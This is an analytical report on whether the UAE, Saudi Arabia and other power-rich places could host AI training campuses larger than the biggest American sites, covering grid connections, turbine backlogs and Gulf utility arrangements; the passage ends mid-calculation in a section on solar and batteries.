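# Gulf States and Other Power-Rich Locations as Hosts for the Largest AI Training Campuses

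## What a training campus needs and what power-rich places offer

A training campus is a group of data-center buildings, usually within about 10 km of one another, whose computers can train AI models. The largest campuses need a gigawatt (GW) or more of electricity, enough for a large city. Most of them are in the United States, where grids are slow to supply that much power to one place. Several governments that have spare electricity or can order new power stations, including those of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, would like to host them instead. Whether any of these places could support a larger single training run than an American site depends on how much power they can supply, how fast they can build, who pays, whether the United States permits the export of the chips, the risk of attack, and who would control the finished model.

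A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model. The chips process a vast body of data in portions, and after each portion they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make its predictions slightly better. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent run by a leading developer at around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take about 400 million years. Companies finish in months by using hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

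Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, and if the trend continues, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, more computation will have to come from better chips or from running more chips at once, which usually takes more power.

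### Why the chips sit together

No single chip can hold a large model, so developers split the work across many chips. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper about training over the ordinary internet, the standard method assumes identical chips running in lockstep, a fast network with a fixed layout, and hardware that one operator owns and that rarely fails. In lockstep, no chip starts the next step until the others have finished the current one, so one slow link delays them all.

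In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Meta engineers Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. The parts of the work that exchange the most data stay inside one zone of a building. Between buildings, Meta uses data parallelism, in which groups of chips process different slices of the data and then pool their corrections to the model's weights. Much of this pooling can happen while the chips are still calculating, so it tolerates slower links. Only 11.3% of the network traffic crossed from one building to another. But these buildings were fairly close together. Regions more than 200 km apart have less bandwidth between them and delays of up to several milliseconds, while the delay for nearly all of Meta's traffic between buildings was 85 microseconds or less.

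If a training run can be spread over many distant sites, an American company can link smaller campuses at home and has less need of a giant one in the Gulf. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds this feasible on paper for a 10 GW run over 23 sites beside existing American gas power stations, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Each site keeps a copy of the model, spends about five seconds on its share of the data, then swaps corrections with the others. The swap takes about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds of signal travel time, so the run lasts at most 5% longer. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a big transatlantic cable, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

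Nobody has published a run like that. Epoch AI notes that the chipmaker Nvidia has tested a similar method on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one weight) across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google trained a much smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, across four American regions over fairly ordinary links by letting each region work semi-independently (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). By comparison, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters. Epoch AI expects companies to take the biggest single sites they can get and to link distant ones only when they have to, because long links add points of failure, every site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links allow. That seems right for the next few years. So a power-rich host has something to sell, but its customers could instead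 build several campuses of about 1 GW at home and connect them with a lot of fibre.

### Why electricity is scarce

The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI, but very large amounts available soon in one place are scarce. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, which would still be only about 3% of global electricity demand.

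The largest sites have grown much faster than power grids expand. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and transformers are also in short supply. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide, though that total includes renewable plants and storage as well as large users.

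A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, a data center running on its own gas plant has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and it doubts that this route is necessarily faster while turbines are in short supply. The power draw of AI servers also repeatedly swings by more than half their rated capacity within a second, so sites need batteries or something similar to smooth it.

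### Gigawatts of what?

People often give the size of a campus in gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or facility power. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the servers, network equipment and storage. Facility power, the total the site draws from its supply, also includes cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Operators usually give PUE as an annual average, but the ratio at full load matters more for planning a power supply. This "peak PUE" tends to be slightly higher because cooling systems work hardest on hot days.

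Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. For a campus with 1 GW of IT power, the second default gives:

1 GW of IT power × 1.4 = 1.4 GW of facility power

The host therefore has to supply 1.4 GW for each gigawatt of IT power, so 1 GW of supply supports only about 0.71 GW of IT power. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had the same ratio at an early stage, when Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. The ratio may be slightly higher at a desert site, since air cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling.

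Some of the IT power goes to other server parts and the network between servers rather than the AI chips. Epoch AI multiplies the three overheads, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, to get 2.44 watts of supply for each watt at the GPUs. About 0.57 GW of the 1.4 GW in the example therefore goes to the GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that a campus uses 60 to 80% of its power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A host cannot count on the unused share, since a training run may need full power on the hottest afternoon of the year. Firm power, meaning electricity available at every hour, therefore matters more than a country's annual surplus.

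Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. A site's capacity is the combined peak speed of its chips divided by that number. Chips run well below their peak speed during training, and Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario assumes 30% of peak.

A campus's computing capacity depends on its chips as well as its power. Abilene has 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, while Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power (1,037 MW) but less computing (about 818,000 H100-equivalents). Newer chips provide more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects about 2.02 million H100-equivalents on 1,000 MW in early 2028, which is over 60% more per megawatt than Abilene has now. A gigawatt added later can therefore support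 more computing than one added earlier, provided that the site can get the newest chips.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Operators rarely publish these numbers, so much of the analysis depends on Epoch AI's estimates. Its researchers find a site in satellite images, news or permits and then count the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat. They use the type of cooler and the number and size of its fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, and then use that to estimate the IT power inside. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. When they know how many chips a site holds, they use that count instead, which is more reliable.

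By Epoch AI's analysis, 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (this factor is unrelated to the PUE). If it estimates 1,000 MW, there is therefore about an 80% chance that the true value is between 710 and 1,400 MW. The estimates can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for one Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

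Permits are among the best evidence about a site's future, but many countries put few of them online, so forecasts for a Gulf campus rely more on company disclosures. Satellite images still show clearly when a building is unfinished, for example when it has no roof.

### From an announcement to a training run

A capacity figure can refer to any of six stages, and the number usually shrinks on the way down.

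| Stage | What exists | Why less may reach the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | A sponsor's figure for the finished site, with or without a date | Later phases may have no money, permits or customer |
| Under construction | Cleared land or building shells, often for the first phase only | Buildings can wait for a substation or turbines |
| Connected to power | A grid link or on-site plant that can serve the load | Operators often take a larger connection than they need at first |
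| Fitted with chips | Servers in the racks | Testing of power, cooling and network takes time |
| Operational | IT power that the installed hardware can draw today | Several users and many kinds of work share the site |
| Assigned to one run | Chips working on the same model at the same time | |

Some sites have power before they have buildings. Plans can also change late. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's withdrawal from an expansion at Abilene as a warning that construction work does not guarantee that a project will go ahead as planned.

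Capacity figures for the UAE's campus range from 5 GW to zero, depending on which stage of the project they describe. The U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gave 5 GW for the planned campus and 1 GW for the part then breaking ground. By late 2026, the builder had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The satellite record in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still showed no operational IT power at that point. The 5 GW plan is no longer firm, because the government has been revising it since the Iran war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It also matters whether a figure refers to IT power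 or total supply. At a PUE of 1.4, 5 GW of IT power would need about 7 GW of supply, while 5 GW of supply would leave about 3.6 GW for the computers.

The last row of the table matters because operational capacity is only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and the actual run may be much smaller. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest American site at about 1.25 GW of IT power, has three users, including its owner. Even a company with a campus to itself does much besides training its next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly a year each. Those are shares of spending over a long period, so a company could still give a whole campus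 to one run for a few months.

### Host, developer, owner and user

"The UAE's computing" could belong to any of several parties. The host state provides the territory and the law, and often controls the electricity supply. The developer constructs the buildings and arranges the power. The chips' owner buys the hardware, and the user decides what to run on it. At Abilene, the host state is the United States, the developer is the data-center company Crusoe, the chips' owner is Oracle and the user is OpenAI. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that the developer of Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, is Khazna, which belongs to the Emirati AI company G42. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips too, and lists OpenAI as the user.

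Hosting a gigawatt of capacity therefore doesn't mean that the UAE can use it. The user is also the hardest party for outsiders to identify. Epoch AI's database lists a user for 71 of 96 sites, with varying confidence.

### What makes a place power-rich

A place can be power-rich in three ways. It may have surplus generation, meaning power stations that could produce more than local customers now use. It may have fuel cheap enough to justify building new plants for a single large customer. Or its government may be able to direct the utility to build plants and lines for a campus without waiting for a queue to clear. Few places have all three. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and the smaller Gulf states are strongest on fuel and state direction, and the region already supplies very large single loads, such as aluminium smelters in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain that draw 1.2 GW and 1.6 GW respectively. France,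 with its nuclear plants, and the hydro-rich regions of the north offer electricity from existing stations. Alberta has natural gas, and Inner Mongolia has coal and wind under a government that can direct its grid companies.

A power surplus can make a place more willing to host a training campus, as well as able to supply it. The IEA notes that where a system has surplus supply, a new load can lower prices by making better use of plants that customers are already paying for. In a tight system, the same load may push prices up. In Britain, by contrast, OpenAI paused a data-center project in April 2026, citing high electricity costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to interface, a European think tank.

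But a country can be rich in power and still have a small grid. All American AI data centers together might need at most about 30 GW by late 2027, or around 5% of American generating capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The UAE's single campus, at full size, could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

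## How large American sites are and what limits them

The five largest AI campuses that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States, even though the country's very large grid is slow to connect new customers. A foreign host has to beat these sites at the size they will be when its own campus opens, so their planned sizes matter too. The operational figures below are Epoch AI's from late November 2026. The planned figures come from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion.

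| Site | Operational IT power, late November 2026 | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | – | – |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
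| Stargate New Mexico | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

A dash means that the site is outside the top five for that column.

The 6 November ranking puts New Carlisle first because it lists Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) traces that figure to mid-June, when the third building had half a roof, and expects 1,531 MW once the building is complete in early 2027. The newer figure of 1,246 MW is about halfway between the two, so part of the third building has probably started up since June. The order of the top two sites is still uncertain, because 1,246 MW is only 1.2 times New Carlisle's 1,037 MW and the estimates are often off by more than that.

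All of these figures are IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Fairwater Wisconsin would need a supply of about 2.7 GW.

### The ten-month doubling

In August 2024 the largest site was Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW. Colossus 2 became the largest in June 2026, with 946 MW. Epoch AI counted six records over that period, three of them at New Carlisle, and fitted an exponential curve to them. By that fit, the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, or doubled about every ten months (90% confidence interval 8 to 13 months). The estimate is based on only six points, each with its own error. When the researchers randomly shifted the dates and sizes 10,000 times, most of the growth factors fell between 1.5 and 2.9 a year.

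The planned sites roughly keep up with this trend until early 2027 and then fall behind. If the record kept growing at the same rate from June 2026, then by May 2028, 1.9 years later, it would be:

946 MW × 2.3^1.9 ≈ 4,600 MW

Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site due by then, is about half that size. A curve fitted to the planned sites doubles only every 20 months. Epoch AI is unsure whether the slowdown is real, because the estimate depends on five uncertain projections.

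One good reason to doubt it is that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the builder of a record site for late 2028 may not have broken ground yet. This is a weaker reason for doubt about May 2028, which is only 17 months away. Colossus 2 took almost 16 months to reach 946 MW, and a new 4.6 GW site would have to add capacity nearly five times as fast. The largest American site in mid-2028 seems much more likely to be 2 to 3 GW.

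Epoch AI found that the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, growing faster than the record for power thanks to newer chips. In June 2026 it projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, which would put computing back on its trend even if power falls behind. Hyperion would then have 2.5 times the computing that Colossus 2 has now, and almost twice that projected for Stargate UAE at the same date.

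A company's total capacity can also grow much faster than the capacity of any one of its sites. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, has 3.6 GW under construction at several sites and plans about 13 GW in 2027. They think the 2027 plan is possible and have identified more than 9 GW of that capacity. Capacity spread over several sites would increase what a foreign host has to match only if SpaceX could link the sites for one training run.

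### How a campus gets power from the grid

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. Companies typically want it within two years, according to Fortune (2026). The utility, often with the regional grid operator, then conducts an interconnection study. Engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and check whether any lines would overload or voltages would sag when demand is highest, including when a major line or power station fails. The study shows which upgrades the grid would need and roughly what they would cost.

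These studies are hard to do well because nobody knows which of the other requests are serious. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor put the queue of large users at ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, at about 410 GW in April 2026. That is more than ten times what all American AI data centers might need by late 2027, so most of the queue is probably speculative or very far off. PNNL, a national laboratory, notes that there is no standard approach to managing these queues, which adds to the uncertainty for developers and utilities.

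After the study, the developer signs an agreement and the utility starts on the upgrades. A gigawatt campus needs at least a large new substation, with transformers to bring the voltage down from the transmission lines. Electrical Contractor reports that large transformers take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers. If the study calls for a new transmission line, Quartz (2026) puts the wait at a decade. Developers therefore look for sites beside strong existing lines.

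The region also needs enough power stations to serve the campus. American power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from a connection request to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Fortune. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, also gives a median of five years in the queue, up from 20 months in 2005. This wait applies to projects that supply power, not to data centers.

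How long a data center waits for a grid connection depends heavily on its location. *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, even a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average, according to Electrical Contractor. A developer who can't wait for full service may have to accept a provisional connection, which is a poor fit for a training campus because an interruption can leave tens of billions of dollars of chips idle.

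The federal government is trying to shorten these waits. In June 2026 FERC, the regulator of interstate transmission, gave the six regional grid operators it oversees 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. Among other things, it asked for more efficient studies and new services for customers who can be flexible about when they use power. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders didn't change any rules by themselves.

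Progress since then has been mixed. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wanted the power to curtail large users that had no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study large users and new power stations together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A one-year study would help, but it wouldn't speed up transformer deliveries. FERC's orders also don't cover ERCOT or the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves Memphis, so they don't directly help Abilene or Colossus 2.

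### Gas turbines as a way round the wait

The other option is to burn gas next to the campus. SpaceX did this at Colossus 2, with turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests it may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster. By April 2026, developers were planning many on-site gas projects, mostly in the United States, according to IEA findings reported by Quartz.

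But buyers now face a long wait for turbines too. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, writes that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. On average, a turbine ordered today would start running in 2031.

The manufacturers' order books mostly support this. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 GW at GE Vernova, 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi, with GE Vernova now scheduling deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy's delivery dates are less clear. In Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), a sales executive says the company is filling orders for 2030 and 2031, but another executive told S&P Global that it was "booked out" until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly. A buyer who moved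 fast might therefore have got a turbine somewhat before 2031.

Gas turbine manufacturers have not kept up with demand. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that put orders at 110 GW in late 2025 and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects prices to reach $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 level.

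For an AI developer, that price is still small. A campus with 1.4 GW of facility power would need about 1.8 to 2.4 GW of turbines, including the IEA's margin of 30 to 70% for off-grid sites. The turbines would then cost:

1.8 to 2.4 million kW × $600 ≈ $1.1 to 1.4 billion

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion when it had 946 MW. Turbines would add perhaps 3 or 4% to that cost, not counting the rest of the gas plant, so a developer can easily justify paying more to get them a year earlier. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy's customers are willing to pay a premium for faster delivery.

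### Do American grids cap the size of a site?

Gigawatt sites are possible in the United States despite the limits of its grids. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, and construction has since confirmed this. SpaceX began clearing land for Colossus 2, next to an existing building, in February 2025 and had 239 MW running by October. New Carlisle grew from 398 MW to 910 MW in the nine months to March 2026.

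Epoch AI measures these build times only from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so they exclude any time the developer spent beforehand finding a site and securing power. A two-year build in one place is therefore consistent with a seven-year wait for power in another. The campuses that exist are also the ones whose developers found a strong grid connection or brought their own generators, so their success is weak evidence about how many more such places are left.

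Colossus 2 combines the two sources of power. It started on gas, and Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that it was also using the grid. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says the new 500-kilovolt link adds almost 1 GW. The utility hasn't confirmed any amount, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

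If Musk is right, the link fits the existing plan for the site. Epoch AI calculated in June that the power equipment there could support about 900 MW of IT power. Another gigawatt of supply, at a PUE of 1.4, would support about 700 MW more. The total of 1.6 GW is close to the 1,531 MW planned for early 2027, so the link alone does not indicate a much larger campus.

American grids therefore limit where the largest campuses can go and how many can exist at once more than they limit how large the biggest can be. The limit on size may tighten after 2028. Companies opening sites before then must already have most of their equipment on order, while a developer starting from nothing today may wait until about 2031 for large turbines. The wait would be similar in the Gulf because the turbine market is global. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*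 (2026) names the Middle East alongside American data centers as a source of the surge in orders. A foreign host's advantage before 2030 thus depends mainly on the power stations it already has or has ordered.

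## How Gulf utilities would power a gigawatt campus

In Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, the state controls the companies that buy electricity from power stations, run the grid and produce the gas, so it can directly order power stations for a gigawatt campus. It still has to wait for the equipment and find enough power for the campus on August afternoons, when air conditioning use is highest.

### Who plans, buys and builds

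Abu Dhabi, where the UAE's 5 GW campus is being built, has its own electricity system. Each year, the state-owned Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) publishes a statement of how much generating and desalination capacity the emirate will need, as MEED's *Abu Dhabi to quit gas-fired generation by 2050* (2024) describes. EWEC then awards projects to developers and signs long contracts to buy the output. It agreed to buy power from one 1.5 GW solar plant for 30 years, according to PV Tech's *Masdar, Engie complete financing for 1.5GW Khazna solar plant*. Developers borrow against these contracts to build the plants, and EWEC decides which plants run at any given hour.

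Two other state-controlled companies, TAQA and Masdar, do much of the building. TAQA owns shares in power stations, and its subsidiary TAQA Transmission builds the high-voltage lines. Masdar, which is 43% owned by TAQA, develops solar and wind. Khaleej Times reports that the three companies are investing AED 36 billion (about $9.8 billion) in a joint programme that includes a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, a solar and battery project that can supply another 1 GW, and grid links to the new demand. Both projects are meant to serve data centers. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says the gas plant is being accelerated under a 24-year contract with EWEC.

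In Abu Dhabi, the company that forecasts the campus's demand also buys the generation to meet it, which removes several steps of the American process. An American developer joins a long queue and depends on others to build enough power stations. Abu Dhabi has no rival applicants to sort through and no dispute between federal and state regulators like the one that blocked most of PJM's plan. Engineers still have to check whether the lines can carry the load, and the utility still buys its transformers and turbines on the world market.

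The arrangement also moves a risk onto the state, because EWEC has promised to buy from the plants for decades even if the campus opens late or never grows to full size. That risk looks fairly small for now. EWEC expects electricity demand to rise 70% between 2026 and 2033, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026), so other customers would soon need the power.

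Saudi Arabia divides the work differently. The Saudi Power Procurement Company, usually called the principal buyer, prepares the feasibility studies, tenders the plants and signs the purchase contracts (Chambers, *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026 Comparisons*, 2026). The government took it over from the Saudi Electricity Company in 2021, according to the International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia Country Commercial Guide*. The Saudi Electricity Company, now called Saudi Energy, runs the national grid and builds power stations whose output it sells to the principal buyer. It owns two new gas plants in Riyadh, totaling 3.4 GW, under 21-year agreements (Argaam, *Saudi Electricity signs deals to buy 2 power plants worth SAR 12.8B*, 2025), and 40% of a 3 GW gas plant in the Eastern Province (Saudi Electricity Co., 2025).

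The Saudi state can also award power projects without a public tender. The principal buyer had publicly tendered only about 43% of the privately developed renewable plants under construction in February 2025, according to MEED's *Saudi power projects hit record high*. The rest were awarded through direct negotiation.

State control does not make electricity plentiful. In May 2025 the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, called demand from data centers "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

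### A 5 GW campus on a Gulf grid

Abu Dhabi has 25 GW of installed capacity and expects to have 50 GW by 2050, Abdulaziz Alobaidli, an official at its Department of Energy, said in The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). The emirate plans to spend more than Dh300 billion (almost $82 billion) on energy and water infrastructure over the next decade. If demand rises 70% by 2033, as EWEC forecasts, growth would have to nearly stop in the mid-2030s for demand to only double by 2050, so the 2050 forecast is probably too low.

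The peak demand figures for Saudi Arabia and EWEC come from the trade journal MEES. EWEC's are for 2022, plus its forecast at the time for 2030. The figures for Dubai, which runs its own utility, come from HiDubai Focus' *DEWA reports record financial and operational performance for 2025*. The last column of the table compares these with a campus with 5 GW of IT power, which would draw 7 GW in total at a PUE of 1.4.

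| Grid | Peak demand | Average demand | 7 GW as a share of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi (EWEC), 2022 | 16.4 GW | – | 43% |
| Abu Dhabi (EWEC), 2030 forecast | 24.3 GW | – | 29% |
| Dubai, 2025 | 11.4 GW | 7.1 GW | 61% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | 77.1 GW | 39.9 GW | 9% |

The averages are a year's electricity (62 terawatt-hours in Dubai and 349 in Saudi Arabia) divided by the hours in a year. The Saudi average is slightly low because it leaves out grid losses.

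Zanon estimates that the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE does today, and other figures support this. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a vendor's press release, cites a Wood Mackenzie figure of 173 terawatt-hours for national demand in 2025. A campus drawing 5 GW around the clock would use 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 25% of that. Epoch AI found that campuses use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. At that rate, if the 5 GW counts only IT power and the campus draws at most 7 GW in total, it would still use 21 to 28% of national demand.

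But the annual total makes the job look easier than it is. Average demand in Saudi Arabia is about half of the summer peak, and it must fall well below that average in winter, when most air conditioners are off. Gulf countries therefore have a lot of idle power stations for much of the year. But a training campus draws about the same power all year, and there is little to spare in August. A campus could use the seasonal surplus by slowing down on the hottest afternoons, but the chips cost so much more than the electricity that few owners would choose to. Each extra gigawatt of campus therefore needs roughly an extra gigawatt of firm power, plus some reserve.

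The UAE has so far dedicated 2 GW from the Al Dhafra gas plant and the Masdar solar project to data centers. At a PUE of 1.4, that would support about 1.4 GW of IT power, enough for the 1 GW Stargate UAE but not for the full 5 GW campus.

Saudi Arabia has more room for large data centers. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) reports that the government wants 3 GW of data centers by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, and may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generation for them by 2030. The country's principal power buyer signed contracts for 24.4 GW of new plants in 2025, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia signed 15 power purchase agreements totalling 24.389GW in 2025*. At least 14 GW of that is wind and solar, so the contracts add much less firm power, but the firm power should still cover the data centers if the plants are finished on time and other demand doesn't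 absorb their output. Getting the power to a particular campus may be harder. Al-Kinani lists grid connections, high-voltage substations and large batteries among the main challenges, and a country with plenty of power can still lack a strong enough substation next to the campus.

### Gas plants and the gas to run them

Gas is the usual source of firm power in the Gulf. The largest new plant in Abu Dhabi is Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW combined-cycle station, which uses the exhaust heat from its gas turbines to drive a steam turbine as well. Its owners secured financing in November 2026 (Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close*, 2026). The contractor has 32 months to build it (Zawya's *Chinese group bags $1.7bln EPC contract for 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP*), and it should start operating in 2029 (Zawya's *TAQA-led consortium awarded 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP in Abu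 Dhabi*).

An older EWEC plan, reported in Zawya's *EWEC forecasts nearly emissions free water production by 2031*, called for 2.5 GW of combined-cycle capacity by 2028. If Taweelah C is that plant, as its size suggests, it is running about a year late. Its 32-month timeline is also longer than the two years or less that the biggest American campuses take to build. A Gulf state powering a campus with a new gas plant of this kind would have to start on the plant well before the campus.

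The construction contract works out at about $650 per kilowatt:

$1.7 billion ÷ 2.6 million kW ≈ $650 per kW

That is barely more than the $600 forecast for turbines alone in 2027. Unless the contract leaves out the turbines, the buyers probably fixed their price before the worst of the shortage.

Saudi Arabia may have done this on a much larger scale. By June 2024, the Saudi Electricity Company had booked about 30 GW of gas turbines in advance for projects at home and abroad, according to industry sources in MEED's *Saudi Electricity Company plans to add 30GW of capacity* (2024). That equals about a quarter of GE Vernova's current backlog. If the report is right and the company kept its bookings, Saudi Arabia can build gas plants in the late 2020s while a new American buyer waits until 2031. The country has had plans to use the turbines, and MEED's *Saudi Arabia prepares to tender 9GW of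 thermal capacity* (2025) describes another 9 GW of gas plants under consideration.

Later buyers in the Gulf have no such advantage. EtihadWE, the utility for the UAE's northern emirates, reserved turbines for a 2.6 GW plant in Ajman only in September 2026, according to MEED's *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant* (2026). Given the manufacturers' order books, the plant is unlikely to supply power before 2030.

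The plants also need gas. A combined-cycle plant turns a little over half of the energy in its gas into electricity. At 55% efficiency, supplying a campus with 1 GW of IT power would take about 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and the 5 GW campus would take about 1 billion. The UAE produces a lot of gas but also imports it from Qatar through the Dolphin pipeline, which delivered about 2 billion cubic feet a day before the war. Stargate UAE would therefore add modestly to gas demand, but the full campus, if it ran on gas alone, would need half as much as the pipeline carried. In his 2025 warning, Al-Mazrouei also said that investment in energy production was lagging behind electricity demand.

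### What Barakah contributes

The UAE also has 5.6 GW of nuclear capacity, all at the Barakah plant on the Gulf coast, which opened years behind schedule. If its four reactors run 90% of the time, they produce:

5.6 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 44 terawatt-hours a year

That is as much as a campus drawing a constant 5 GW would use. But other customers already use Barakah's electricity. If the campus bought all of it, gas plants would have to generate more to supply those customers, and the country would need just as much new firm power as before. A contract with Barakah could let an AI company say that it runs on clean electricity, which may matter to some customers, but it would not make a larger campus possible.

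### Firm power from solar panels and batteries

Masdar and EWEC plan to supply 1 GW of solar power day and night from a project in the desert of Al Dhafra. The project will combine 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries and cost $6.1 billion, according to Masdar (2026).

A simple energy balance shows why a 1 GW supply needs so many panels. Over a day it has to deliver 24 GWh. The think tank Ember, whose modelling appears in Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*, allows for roughly 15 hours of darkness in winter. During those hours the batteries have to deliver 15 GWh, and during the other nine the panels can supply 9 GWh directly. Batteries lose some energy each time they charge and discharge. With the 90% efficiency that pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025)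 takes from Ember, the panels have to produce:

9 GWh + 15 GWh ÷ 0.9 ≈ 25.7 GWh a day

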